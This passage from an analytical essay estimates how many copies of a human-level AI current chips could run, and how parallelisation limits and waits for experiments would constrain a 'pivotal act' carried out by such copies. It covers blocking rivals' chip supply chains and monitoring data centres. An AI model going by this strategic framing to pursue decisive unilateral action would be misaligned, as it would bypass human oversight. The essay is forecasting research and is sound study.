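| 10× | 28 | 220 million | 280 | 12 million |
| 50× | 140 | 35 million | 1,400 | None |

The fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, or 1.7 milliseconds per token, takes up a larger share of a faster copy's time. At 140 tokens a second, a copy has 7 milliseconds for each token, and the delay takes nearly a quarter of that. At 280 tokens a second, it takes almost half. The last entry is empty because 1,400 tokens a second is far above the rack's limit, however few copies it runs.

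NVIDIA reports that on Artificial Analysis' test, one GB300 chip served 57.5 programming agents at once, each writing about 30 tokens a second. The test used a different Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If all 3.4 million chips did as well, they would serve 195 million agents, which is close to the 220 million in the table.

No single laboratory has all the chips the table assumes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a fifth of the table's total. The best models also cost more to run than Kimi. Judging by prices and likely profit margins, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs about four times as much. Together these corrections reduce the 220 million copies at human speed with long reasoning to 11 million, not far from the 7 million that Epoch AI estimated by a different method. Long documents reduce the count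 further. With 128,000 tokens to read per request, the same chips generate a twelfth as many tokens as with 25,000.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The gains from newer chips are largest when copies run fast. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its Vera Rubin system as from the GB300 when each system generated 160 tokens a second per user.

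Running many copies is much easier than running them fast. Existing chips could run a population close to the one Karnofsky imagined for 2036, if a model that needs as little compute as Kimi could do everything a person can do at a computer. But a pivotal act also depends on how much thinking the copies can do in the three months to two years that Yudkowsky gives the leaders. With long reasoning, a Blackwell rack can run one copy at about 14 times human speed at most, so the copy could do roughly three to 28 years of human thinking in that time. None of these machines comes close to the 10,000-fold speedup of Arbital's emulated researchers.

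Smaller models would allow more copies to run and make each one faster, since they need less arithmetic and a chip can fetch their parameters sooner. Dean expected the leading company to shrink its research model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while making it more capable. Together with more chips, that would double the number of copies to 600,000 and nearly double their speed, to 430 tokens a second. If there were a low ceiling on capability, the model couldn't become much more capable, but the ceiling wouldn't stop it from becoming smaller.

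## How much each added copy contributes

A laboratory running 11 million copies of a researcher won't make progress 11 million times as fast as one researcher would. A car maker that doubles its factories, machines and staff can make at least twice as many cars. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell (2026) draws this contrast in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* to explain why the value of extra researchers depends on how well they can divide up the work.

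Workers can duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two AI agents on a programming task that separately built the same two features within 13 minutes. The second version of each feature did not improve the best score. One agent had announced its plan for the second feature, but the other would have learned of it only by rereading the right note. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* worried that 1,000 AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over.

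A toy model illustrates how the losses build up. Suppose 100 useful ideas are within reach and each researcher finds one at random. On average, ten researchers find nine or ten different ideas and 20 find about 18, so doubling the team nearly doubles the result. But 100 researchers find about 63 and 200 find about 87, a gain of a little over a third. A thousand find practically all of them, so a second thousand would find almost nothing new. Assigning each researcher a different idea would raise the total for the team of 100 from about 63 to 100, but it wouldn't help the team of 1,000, because there are only 100 ideas to find.

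Those 100 ideas may lead to others, but only after somebody has found the first 100. Extra researchers can shorten each round of work without reducing the number of rounds. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, illustrate this with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month.

Somebody also has to combine the results. Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that a software team's communication overhead grows with the square of its size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this rule to teams of people and AIs. Ten people who must all keep each other informed form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form almost 500,000. If each colleague took up 0.1% of a worker's day, a team of 500 would do the work of 250 undistracted people, while a team of 1,000 would do almost nothing but communicate. Large organisations avoid this by dividing work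 so that most staff never need to deal with each other, which is possible only if the task can be split that way.

### The exponent λ

Economists usually fold all these losses into one number:

effective labour = N^λ

N is the number of researchers, and λ is the parallelisation exponent, normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many. The formula comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give its usual form, which in words is:

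rate of improvement = N^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the technology's current level, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Economists call the losses that λ captures "stepping on toes". λ is also an elasticity, meaning that 1% more researchers make progress λ% faster.

It is hard to estimate λ from history. When a technology improves by a steady percentage each year, λ times the growth rate of the research workforce equals β times the growth rate of the technology. Records of both growth rates therefore give only the ratio of λ to β. If a field needs ever more researchers to keep up its pace, they may be getting in each other's way, or the easy ideas may have run out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise finds that the data determine λ only in combination with other parameters. After adjusting for the computing that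 experiments need, Davidson and Houlden's median for the ratio in AI software is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A ratio of 1.2 could mean a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.33, or a λ of 0.8 with a β of 0.67. Forecasting whether AI progress will keep accelerating requires the ratio, but planning a project that lasts a few months requires λ itself.

Direct estimates are scarce. Greenblatt once used 0.4 in an argument because it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and he believes it comes from studies of software engineering. Another forecaster used 0.4 as a median but acknowledged that very little evidence supports any particular value. That forecaster also thought the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt's own median is about 0.55 for the team sizes he thinks matter.

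Some of the disagreement may be about what λ includes. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research effort combines thinking with computing power for experiments:

research effort = labour^α × computing^(1−α)

The exponent λ applies to the combination of researchers and chips, so if a laboratory adds only researchers, its effective exponent on researchers is λ × α. With a λ of 0.7 and an α of 0.6, for example, the effective exponent is 0.42, though duplicated work among the researchers accounts for only part of the loss. Some steps of a pivotal act might need few experiments, and for those, an exponent that includes a shortage of experimental computing would be too low.

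### A thousand workers or one fast one

A mind running ten times as fast finishes its work in a tenth of the time, provided it never has to wait for anything else. Under that condition, we can use λ to convert a number of researchers into an equivalent speedup for one researcher. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers are worth one working at 16 times normal speed, because 1,000^0.4 is about 16. If λ is 0.55, they are worth one working at 45 times normal speed.

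| λ | Gain from 2 times the workers | From 50 times | From 1,000 times | From 1,000,000 times | Increase in workers that matches a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4 | 16 | 100,000 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 16 | 250 | 320 times |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 45 | 2,000 | 66 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 15 | 130 | 16,000 | 27 times |

At a λ of 0.4, having fifty times as many workers gives about a fivefold gain, while making them fifty times faster gives a fiftyfold gain. The thousandth worker adds about 0.6% of what the first one did, and the millionth about 0.01%. Extra copies are still worth having if they are cheap, but a population of millions contributes much less than its size suggests.

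The exchange rate also affects how an operator should use a fixed stock of chips. Romeo Dean's two setups for 1,000 chips ran either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 copies that were each 30 times faster. At a λ of 0.4, having 440 times as many copies is equivalent to only an 11-fold speedup, so the fast setup gets 2.6 times as much done. At 0.7, it is equivalent to a 71-fold speedup, and the slow setup is better by a similar margin. The two break even at a λ of 0.56, almost exactly Greenblatt's median, so his estimate barely favors either setup. Smaller speedups are easier to justify. On the Blackwell chips discussed earlier, making copies with long reasoning ten times faster cuts their number by a factor of about 18, which still gets more done for any λ below about 0.8.

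Greenblatt doubts that an exponent as low as 0.4 can hold all the way down to a single worker. If it did, a thousand average researchers and engineers at OpenAI would achieve no more than one of them working 16 times as fast. He finds it only very slightly plausible that even the company's best researcher could compete with the whole company at that speed. A λ of 0.2 would require only a fourfold speedup, which he considers even crazier. But 0.4 seems reasonable to him for adding people to an already large team, where going from 100 researchers to 1,000 would be equivalent to a 2.5-fold speedup.

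So λ probably falls as a team grows. The thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* roughly corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 for an increase from 800 staff to 4,000, and 0.3 for an increase from 4,000 to 200,000. The fivefold increase and the fiftyfold increase therefore each multiply effective labour by about three. Greenblatt made the second exponent low on purpose, to avoid exaggerating what 200,000 copies could do. In the toy model with 100 ideas, the exponent also falls, from 0.93 when the team grows from 10 to 20, to 0.45 from 100 to 200, and to practically zero beyond 1,000. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume a constant exponent either. A figure that fits human teams of a few thousand may be far too high for a team of millions.

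### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the standard formula is wrong in principle for very large numbers of researchers. It implies that for any λ above zero, enough researchers can make a technology advance at any speed. He gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. They have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds to double productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes. But if a thousand of them would take a year, the formula implies that, at a λ of 0.4, about 630 trillion could do it in ten minutes.

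He therefore adds another input, which he calls "parallelization technology". It covers whatever people need in order to divide up research, carry out the parts at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. In simplified form:

effective research = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that current tools can absorb)

With an accurate simulator of the production line, engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell also mentions Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing power at a time. Better tools, including better robots, might let engineers rebuild the factory much faster, since the limit he describes isn't physically fixed.

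A laboratory also couldn't avoid the limit by using more chips to try every possibility at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

Trammell's main interest is in what happens after AI takes over AI research. In the usual models, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, those researchers find still better algorithms, and progress may accelerate without end. He considers three cases:

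1. The tools for parallel work improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The usual models are then right.
2. The tools improve more slowly than the supply of research effort but faster than the technology itself. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

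Even if intelligence has a low ceiling, this loop could keep making copies cheaper to run, so their numbers might grow much faster than anyone's ability to use them.

The factory example is convincing evidence that a limit exists, but it gives little idea of where the limit is. Ten minutes may be too short for even one round of testing, whereas copies working on a pivotal act would have months. Trammell doesn't claim to know where the limit is either. He writes that it might not even delay an intelligence explosion, and that hardly anyone has studied it. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, which would explain why historical data contain so little evidence about the limit.

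A single sharp limit is probably also too simple an assumption. In the toy model, each new copy contributes gradually less, and the operator of a growing team would notice the decline long before new copies contributed nothing. The limit also depends on the task. A plan with 100 independent parts can use 100 times as many copies as any one part. Checking the world's software for security flaws might keep millions of copies busy, while designing one new device might occupy only a few hundred.

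### Working to a deadline

The limit could decide whether a project with a deadline of months succeeds. Suppose a laboratory has six months to do work that would take 1,000 researchers ten years, so it has to go 20 times faster. Under the standard formula, it would need about 1.8 million copies at a λ of 0.4, or about 230,000 at 0.55. The 11 million human-speed copies that a company with OpenAI's chips might run would be more than enough in both cases.

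Suppose the project can use at most 100,000 researchers at once. At a λ of 0.4 the work takes 19 months, and at 0.55 it takes nine to ten months. The laboratory misses its deadline either way, and more than 99% of its copies have nothing useful to do. Buying more chips to run more copies wouldn't help. The laboratory would do better to run fewer, faster copies or to work on raising the limit.

But raising the limit takes research, and Trammell expects that research to face the same constraints as any other. Better tools might keep up with a growing number of copies over several decades, but in six months the laboratory will mostly have to use the tools it started with. A laboratory that built its simulators, test systems and agent-management software in advance would therefore start with a higher limit than one that bought chips and left organising the copies until later.

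Trammell concedes that AI copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they don't need years of education and can share machine-readable code and experiment logs. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work in parallel. Copies also presumably wouldn't leave to start competing companies. He calls their shared biases a severe limitation of today's models, but expects that developers will eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than human ones.

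The one-time jump matters more for a pivotal act than for an intelligence explosion, because a pivotal act has to happen only once. Trammell points out that even a large jump leaves a finite limit, which a population that keeps growing may eventually reach. If the jump raised the limit in the example from 100,000 researchers to 10 million, the project would take about three months at a λ of 0.4, and the laboratory would comfortably meet its deadline. One reader of Trammell's argument expects an even larger change if AIs learn to exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages. That would remove most of the coordination problem, leaving experiments that have to run in sequence as the main obstacle.

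### Attempts to measure the limit

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. The experiment has to distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the difficulty of finding ideas once the easy ones are gone. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

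The paper behind his argument, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second method, which is to study the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each improvement works without the others, different people could have found them all at the same time. If many are useful only when combined with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

Some work on NanoGPT exists, but it doesn't vary how many researchers work together. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by agents from 18 models, some lasting eight days. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That figure measures how much effort the next idea takes, and would be the same whether one person did the work or many shared it.

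*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) varies the number of agents, though only from one to four. On nanochat-autoresearch, the task most like the one Trammell suggested, four parallel agents brought no gain. They helped on three other tasks, raising the average best score by 21% on one of them. Four agents are too few to locate a limit, but the lack of gain on nanochat-autoresearch is discouraging.

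The closest study to his full experiment is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, ranging from GPU code to formal mathematics. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, the first 50 achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from all 100. On four of the tasks, the researchers also put larger groups into one team with a shared forum. All four scores fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Splitting the 100 agents into ten separate teams raised the scores by 8% to 30% over the single team.

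On those four tasks, a single team with a shared forum performed best at some size below 100 agents, and reorganising the agents alone made better use of them. A constant λ above zero can't describe a team that gets worse as it grows, but Brooks's rule can. The scores don't give a value for λ, because twice the score need not mean twice the progress. The agents also ran on a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, and better models may cooperate better. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging trend on a set of unfamiliar puzzles, where teams solved up to four times as many as independent agents would have, and the advantage grew with team size.

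Nobody has published a comparable measurement with thousands of agents. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a project that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once, but its developers haven't yet tested the effect of changing that number. They did find a bottleneck in GPU scheduling. Early on, each agent reserved a GPU while it did preparatory work that didn't need one, so agents queued for GPUs that were busy only about 13% of the time. More agents would probably have made the queue longer. After the developers moved the preparation out of the reserved time and made several other changes at once, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many candidate programs an hour.

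## What faster thinking gains, and what it must wait for

Extra copies can't shorten a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The length of the longest such chain in a task is the task's serial depth. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 person-years of work in total and includes one chain of reasoning that would take a single person two years. A thousand copies working at human speed need at least two years to finish it, and so do 100,000 copies. A thousand copies working ten times as fast could finish in about two and a half months. As a rule:

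shortest possible time = the larger of (total work ÷ (copies × speed)) and (longest chain ÷ speed)

Adding copies lets more work happen at once, but it doesn't shorten a chain of steps that must be done in order. Making each copy faster shortens the chain too, so speed helps more than numbers on tasks with long chains. On tasks that split into many independent parts, such as checking a million separate files for errors, the two help about equally.

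But thinking faster does not speed up anything else, including computer experiments. Trammell points out that many of the calculations in such an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips to finish any one of them sooner.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share, so the rest of the program limits the total gain. The same arithmetic applies to a mind that speeds up while the world around it doesn't. If a project at human pace spends a share w of its time waiting on the world, and thought then runs s times faster:

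speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

For example, a project might take 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and ten spent waiting. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes 1.8 days but the waiting still takes ten, so the project finishes in 11.8 days, about 8.5 times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 14 times faster | 50 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 34 | 99 |
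| 10% | 6.1 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A Blackwell rack can run a copy that needs long reasoning at about 14 times human speed at most, while Arbital's emulated researchers run at 10,000 times. On a project that spends half its time waiting, this difference hardly matters. Once thought is fast, a laboratory gains more by cutting the waits than by speeding up thought further. At 50 times human speed and 10% waiting, doubling the speed raises the total gain from 8.5 to 9.2, while halving the waiting raises it to 14.5. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the same calculation to science as a whole and finds that if AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 65% faster.

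The share of a project spent waiting is hard to measure because people fill their waits with other work. A researcher who starts a training run on Friday evening and checks the results on Monday morning is unlikely to say that the weekend delayed the project. For an AI thinking at 50 times human speed, the same wait is equivalent to more than four months.

Fast copies can use such a wait to plan ahead. Three months at 50 times human speed is more than 12 years of thought, enough to prepare a response to every result an experiment might plausibly give, so that the next step starts at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions John Gustafson's well-known 1988 reply to Amdahl, that people with more computing power usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Taking on a bigger problem may help a team that wants a better plan, but it doesn't help one that needs the result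 before a rival gets there.

### What a fast mind waits for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known list of such limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AIs thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what else would hold them back. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, he compares them to the pilots of an air force. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much if the air force has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, lists his five limiting factors:

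- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist, or the work may be impossible without them.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

All five waits would limit a superhuman mind as well. A plan that has to wait a year for a factory takes at least a year, whoever thought of it. So the waits narrow the gap between many fast human-level copies and one superhuman mind, except where the superhuman mind would see a way to avoid them.

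Even a project carried out entirely on computers has to wait for training runs to finish. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of a leading training run at three months or more, which would use up all of the shortest period that Yudkowsky gives the leaders. A laboratory can use better software almost immediately, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

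Work involving living things is slower still, and it delays defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one by one. They expect protective measures in general to depend more on physical work than threats do. Computer security is a partial exception, because attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, though a defender may still have to wait for its own organisation to approve a fix. Many ideas for a pivotal act involve protecting something, so this asymmetry would make them harder to carry out.

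Even research that needs no laboratory can involve waiting for other people. An economist who wants to study US government records has to propose the project to the Census Bureau, get its approval, use a special data centre and pass a disclosure check at the end. A copy working 50 times faster would write the code in minutes but wait just as long for the approvals.

### Weak links

The economics paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops a more general version of Amdahl's law. It treats production as a set of essential tasks, called weak links. If the economy could do every task but one in unlimited amounts, total output would still be no larger than the output of the remaining task.

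In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same idea to research. His model uses one number for the strength of the bottlenecks. When that number is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of how well researchers do each task, which is the kind of average in Amdahl's law. An earlier study he co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, estimated a value of about −1 for the typical field. That study compared teams that differed in their people, not their machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

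Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law then gives a speed-up of 1.5, because the other two thirds of the work stays as slow as before. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory in his model also moves the money it saves to the tasks that remain slow. Extra money speeds up tasks that are short of staff or equipment, but not tasks that take a fixed time, for which the lower figure is more realistic.

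Progress speeds up much more when AI takes over more of the tasks that people now do. If AI had infinite ability at a quarter of those tasks, progress would be at most four times faster, and at 90% of them it could be 225 times faster. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the tasks, no matter how capable it is. Machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to achieve that acceleration if AI did 60% of the tasks, or about ten times as productive if it did 80%.

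This result favours human-level copies, because it makes doing most tasks competently more valuable than doing a few superbly, and the copies can by definition do anything a skilled person does at a computer. But they can't do the physical part of the work. Jones expects huge gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. He points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

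Forecasts for the whole economy depend heavily on how quickly the last weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti's model projects growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075 when fitted to the history of American private business, but infinite incomes around 2060 when fitted to the computer industry. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to this assumption. A pivotal act is less demanding because only the steps in its own plan need to go faster.

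Weak links might even help a group that wanted to stop other people's AI projects. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. Building advanced chips, for example, takes a long series of essential steps, and a group that could keep one of them blocked wouldn't need to touch the rest. A group that wanted to make the world's computers secure wouldn't have this shortcut.

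### Shortening the wait

The most direct way to avoid waiting for physical processes is to simulate them, as the engineers in Trammell's robot factory could do with their production line. But the engineers would first have to know how the real machines behave, and finding out may take the same experiments that the simulator is meant to replace. Fast copies would also have to wait for the simulator to run.

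Smaller experiments finish sooner and use fewer chips. AI researchers already use the results of very small models to predict how large ones will perform. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five AI researchers, interviewees said that the time needed to write code usually limits small experiments, so fast copies could run many more of them. But some methods work only on large models. One interviewee's example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models might well have dropped it.

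Better design would let a laboratory learn more from each experiment. Copies could watch every run continuously and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also catch subtle mistakes beforehand, including misguided questions that a researcher might otherwise recognise only after seeing the result. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies might identify more of them.

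Faster thinking can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but not how long each remaining one takes. If a project needs ten rounds of testing that take three months each, excellent planning might reduce them to two, shortening the testing from two and a half years to six months. The project would still need at least one round, so it can't take less than three months unless somebody invents a quicker test.

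Inventing quicker tests may be the best use of the copies' time. Amodei's essay credits many of the largest advances in biology to a few general tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, which let researchers work around biology's complexity without first understanding it. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested using the extra thinking to develop laboratories that give physical results very quickly. Those laboratories might look nothing like the ones people work in. They would take time to build, so the idea suits a plan lasting several years better than one lasting several months.

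### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forethought asked its five interviewees how much faster AI research would go if a company replaced every employee with 30 copies that had the same skills and thought 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much labour without improving the quality of any mind, which is very close to the situation under a low ceiling on intelligence. The question assumed that the company's computing power would keep growing at its usual rate and that the chips needed to run the copies would be free.

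The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between two and 20 times faster. Most of them said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said this was already a problem, since there was a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Some work would be slowed much less because it needs little computing, such as writing better instructions for existing models, giving them better tools, or adapting a model to a special purpose.

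Amdahl's law gives a sense of how far apart these guesses are, even though they came from people who did AI research for a living. If we ignore the extra copies and count only the thirtyfold speed, a twofold gain means that AI research spends about 48% of its time waiting, and a 20-fold gain means less than 2%.

Five people is also a tiny sample. Forethought found them through its own contacts, and thinks they mostly represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, long before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, so the interviewees had to imagine nearly everything about the scenario. Some also doubted that a company would keep its computing power fixed, because with so much cheap labour it would probably have many of the copies earn money and buy chips.

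### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt approaches the same problem in reverse by asking how much a company would lose if its staff became slower. He compares three companies that use the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
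| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired quickly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced its staff with 200,000 AI copies that work 50 times as fast. Each copy does 50 years of work in a calendar year, but the company's 10 million chips run no faster than before. For each year of work a copy does, the chips therefore do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would in a calendar year.

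Greenblatt expects SlowCorp to do badly. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is around 20 times. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would gain little because computing power is the real limit ought to explain why SlowCorp would lose so much with the same amount of it. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as many or worked at a tenth of the speed.

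No member of AutomatedCorp's staff is better than the best humans, so the thought experiment bears directly on what copies could do without superhuman intelligence. If Greenblatt is right, they could do 20 years of AI research in one year. Part of that gain comes from raising the average researcher to the level of the best, rather than from speed and numbers, so an owner whose model was only as good as a typical researcher should expect less.

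Even a 20-fold gain may be too high an estimate for a real company, because Greenblatt allows for a shortage of chips but asks readers to ignore the wait for training runs that take a fixed time. On paper, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a single training run with 50,000 H100s. The real company would have to complete that run in five weeks on 2.5 million H100s, which is possible only if the work can be divided well enough among the chips. By Amdahl's law, thinking 50 times faster produces a 20-fold gain only if waiting makes up no more than about 3% of the original working time.

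The shortage of chips alone is severe. Greenblatt supposes that algorithms have improved enough to train a model about as good as GPT-4 in only 15,000 hours on one H100. With one chip each, AutomatedCorp's researchers could train such a model at most once every 20 subjective months, which would leave them a lot of time to think about each experiment.

Greenblatt considers several reasons why a company might lose more from slower staff than it would gain from faster ones. A week may be unnaturally short, since people need a few days just to get started. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if that seems fairer, and adds that 50 years may be worth more than 50 separate single years. His staff numbers already allow for the falling value of extra workers (the exponent λ).

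The objection about talent is harder to answer under a low ceiling. SlowCorp loses its best people, who may be responsible for much of a company's progress, but AutomatedCorp gains nobody better than the best people NormalCorp already had. For the two steps to match, AutomatedCorp would need researchers well beyond the human range. Greenblatt left such researchers out to keep the example within familiar limits, but a low ceiling rules them out altogether. If a few exceptional people matter most, SlowCorp's failure is weak evidence that AutomatedCorp would succeed.

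A company may also have roughly the right balance of staff and computing, so that losing some of either would hurt more than adding to it would help. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times more water hardly improves it. He doubts that AI research is so delicately balanced. Researchers' computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and neither staff nor computing stopped being useful at any point.

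A commenter replied that this history is weaker evidence than it seems, because progress may depend on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number hasn't grown nearly as much, because the models have grown too. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. Training with about a thousandth of the compute would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which fast copies might soon make up. The commenter thought this could work, but doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran.

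Greenblatt's last argument is that we don't know whether our own thinking is slow. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people, and whose researchers were no better than our median, could tell the same story about three companies. To them, the step up to AutomatedCorp would look much like our step up from SlowCorp. They would be wrong to assume that faster minds gain little, and we may be wrong to assume it too. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely presumes that human speed is about as fast as is useful, but it carries less weight against someone with direct evidence about what limits research today.

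### Can thinking replace computing power?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only attempt to settle with company data whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and it gives two opposite answers. It uses figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, a laboratory short of chips can largely compensate with more thinking. If it is below 1, the laboratory can't, and extra thinking soon becomes almost useless.

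Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as computing became far cheaper relative to wages during those years. Companies bought much more computing per employee, and from this Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computing good substitutes.

They then counted experiments instead of raw computing. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

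Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing for research and development and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates could still hold if the true ratio was different but constant. If it changed much, both could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

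In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called these findings inconclusive and listed no newer estimate. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed, and say it depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Tadepalli's model doesn't include computing for experiments.

Whether thinking can replace experiments affects how an owner should use a fixed stock of chips, because copies and experiments compete for them. If it can, the owner should use most of the chips to run copies. If it can't, the owner should run only as many copies as it takes to plan the experiments well.

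But this evidence is all about improving AI, which the copies have less reason to do under a low ceiling. They could still try to make themselves cheaper and faster to run, and they might need large experiments to check whether they are safe to trust. Other parts of a pivotal act, such as finding flaws in software or planning how to monitor data centres, may need very few large training runs. For those tasks, the interviewees' guesses and Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate are probably too low, until the plan reaches a step that depends on factories or governments.

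## Making many attempts and keeping the best one

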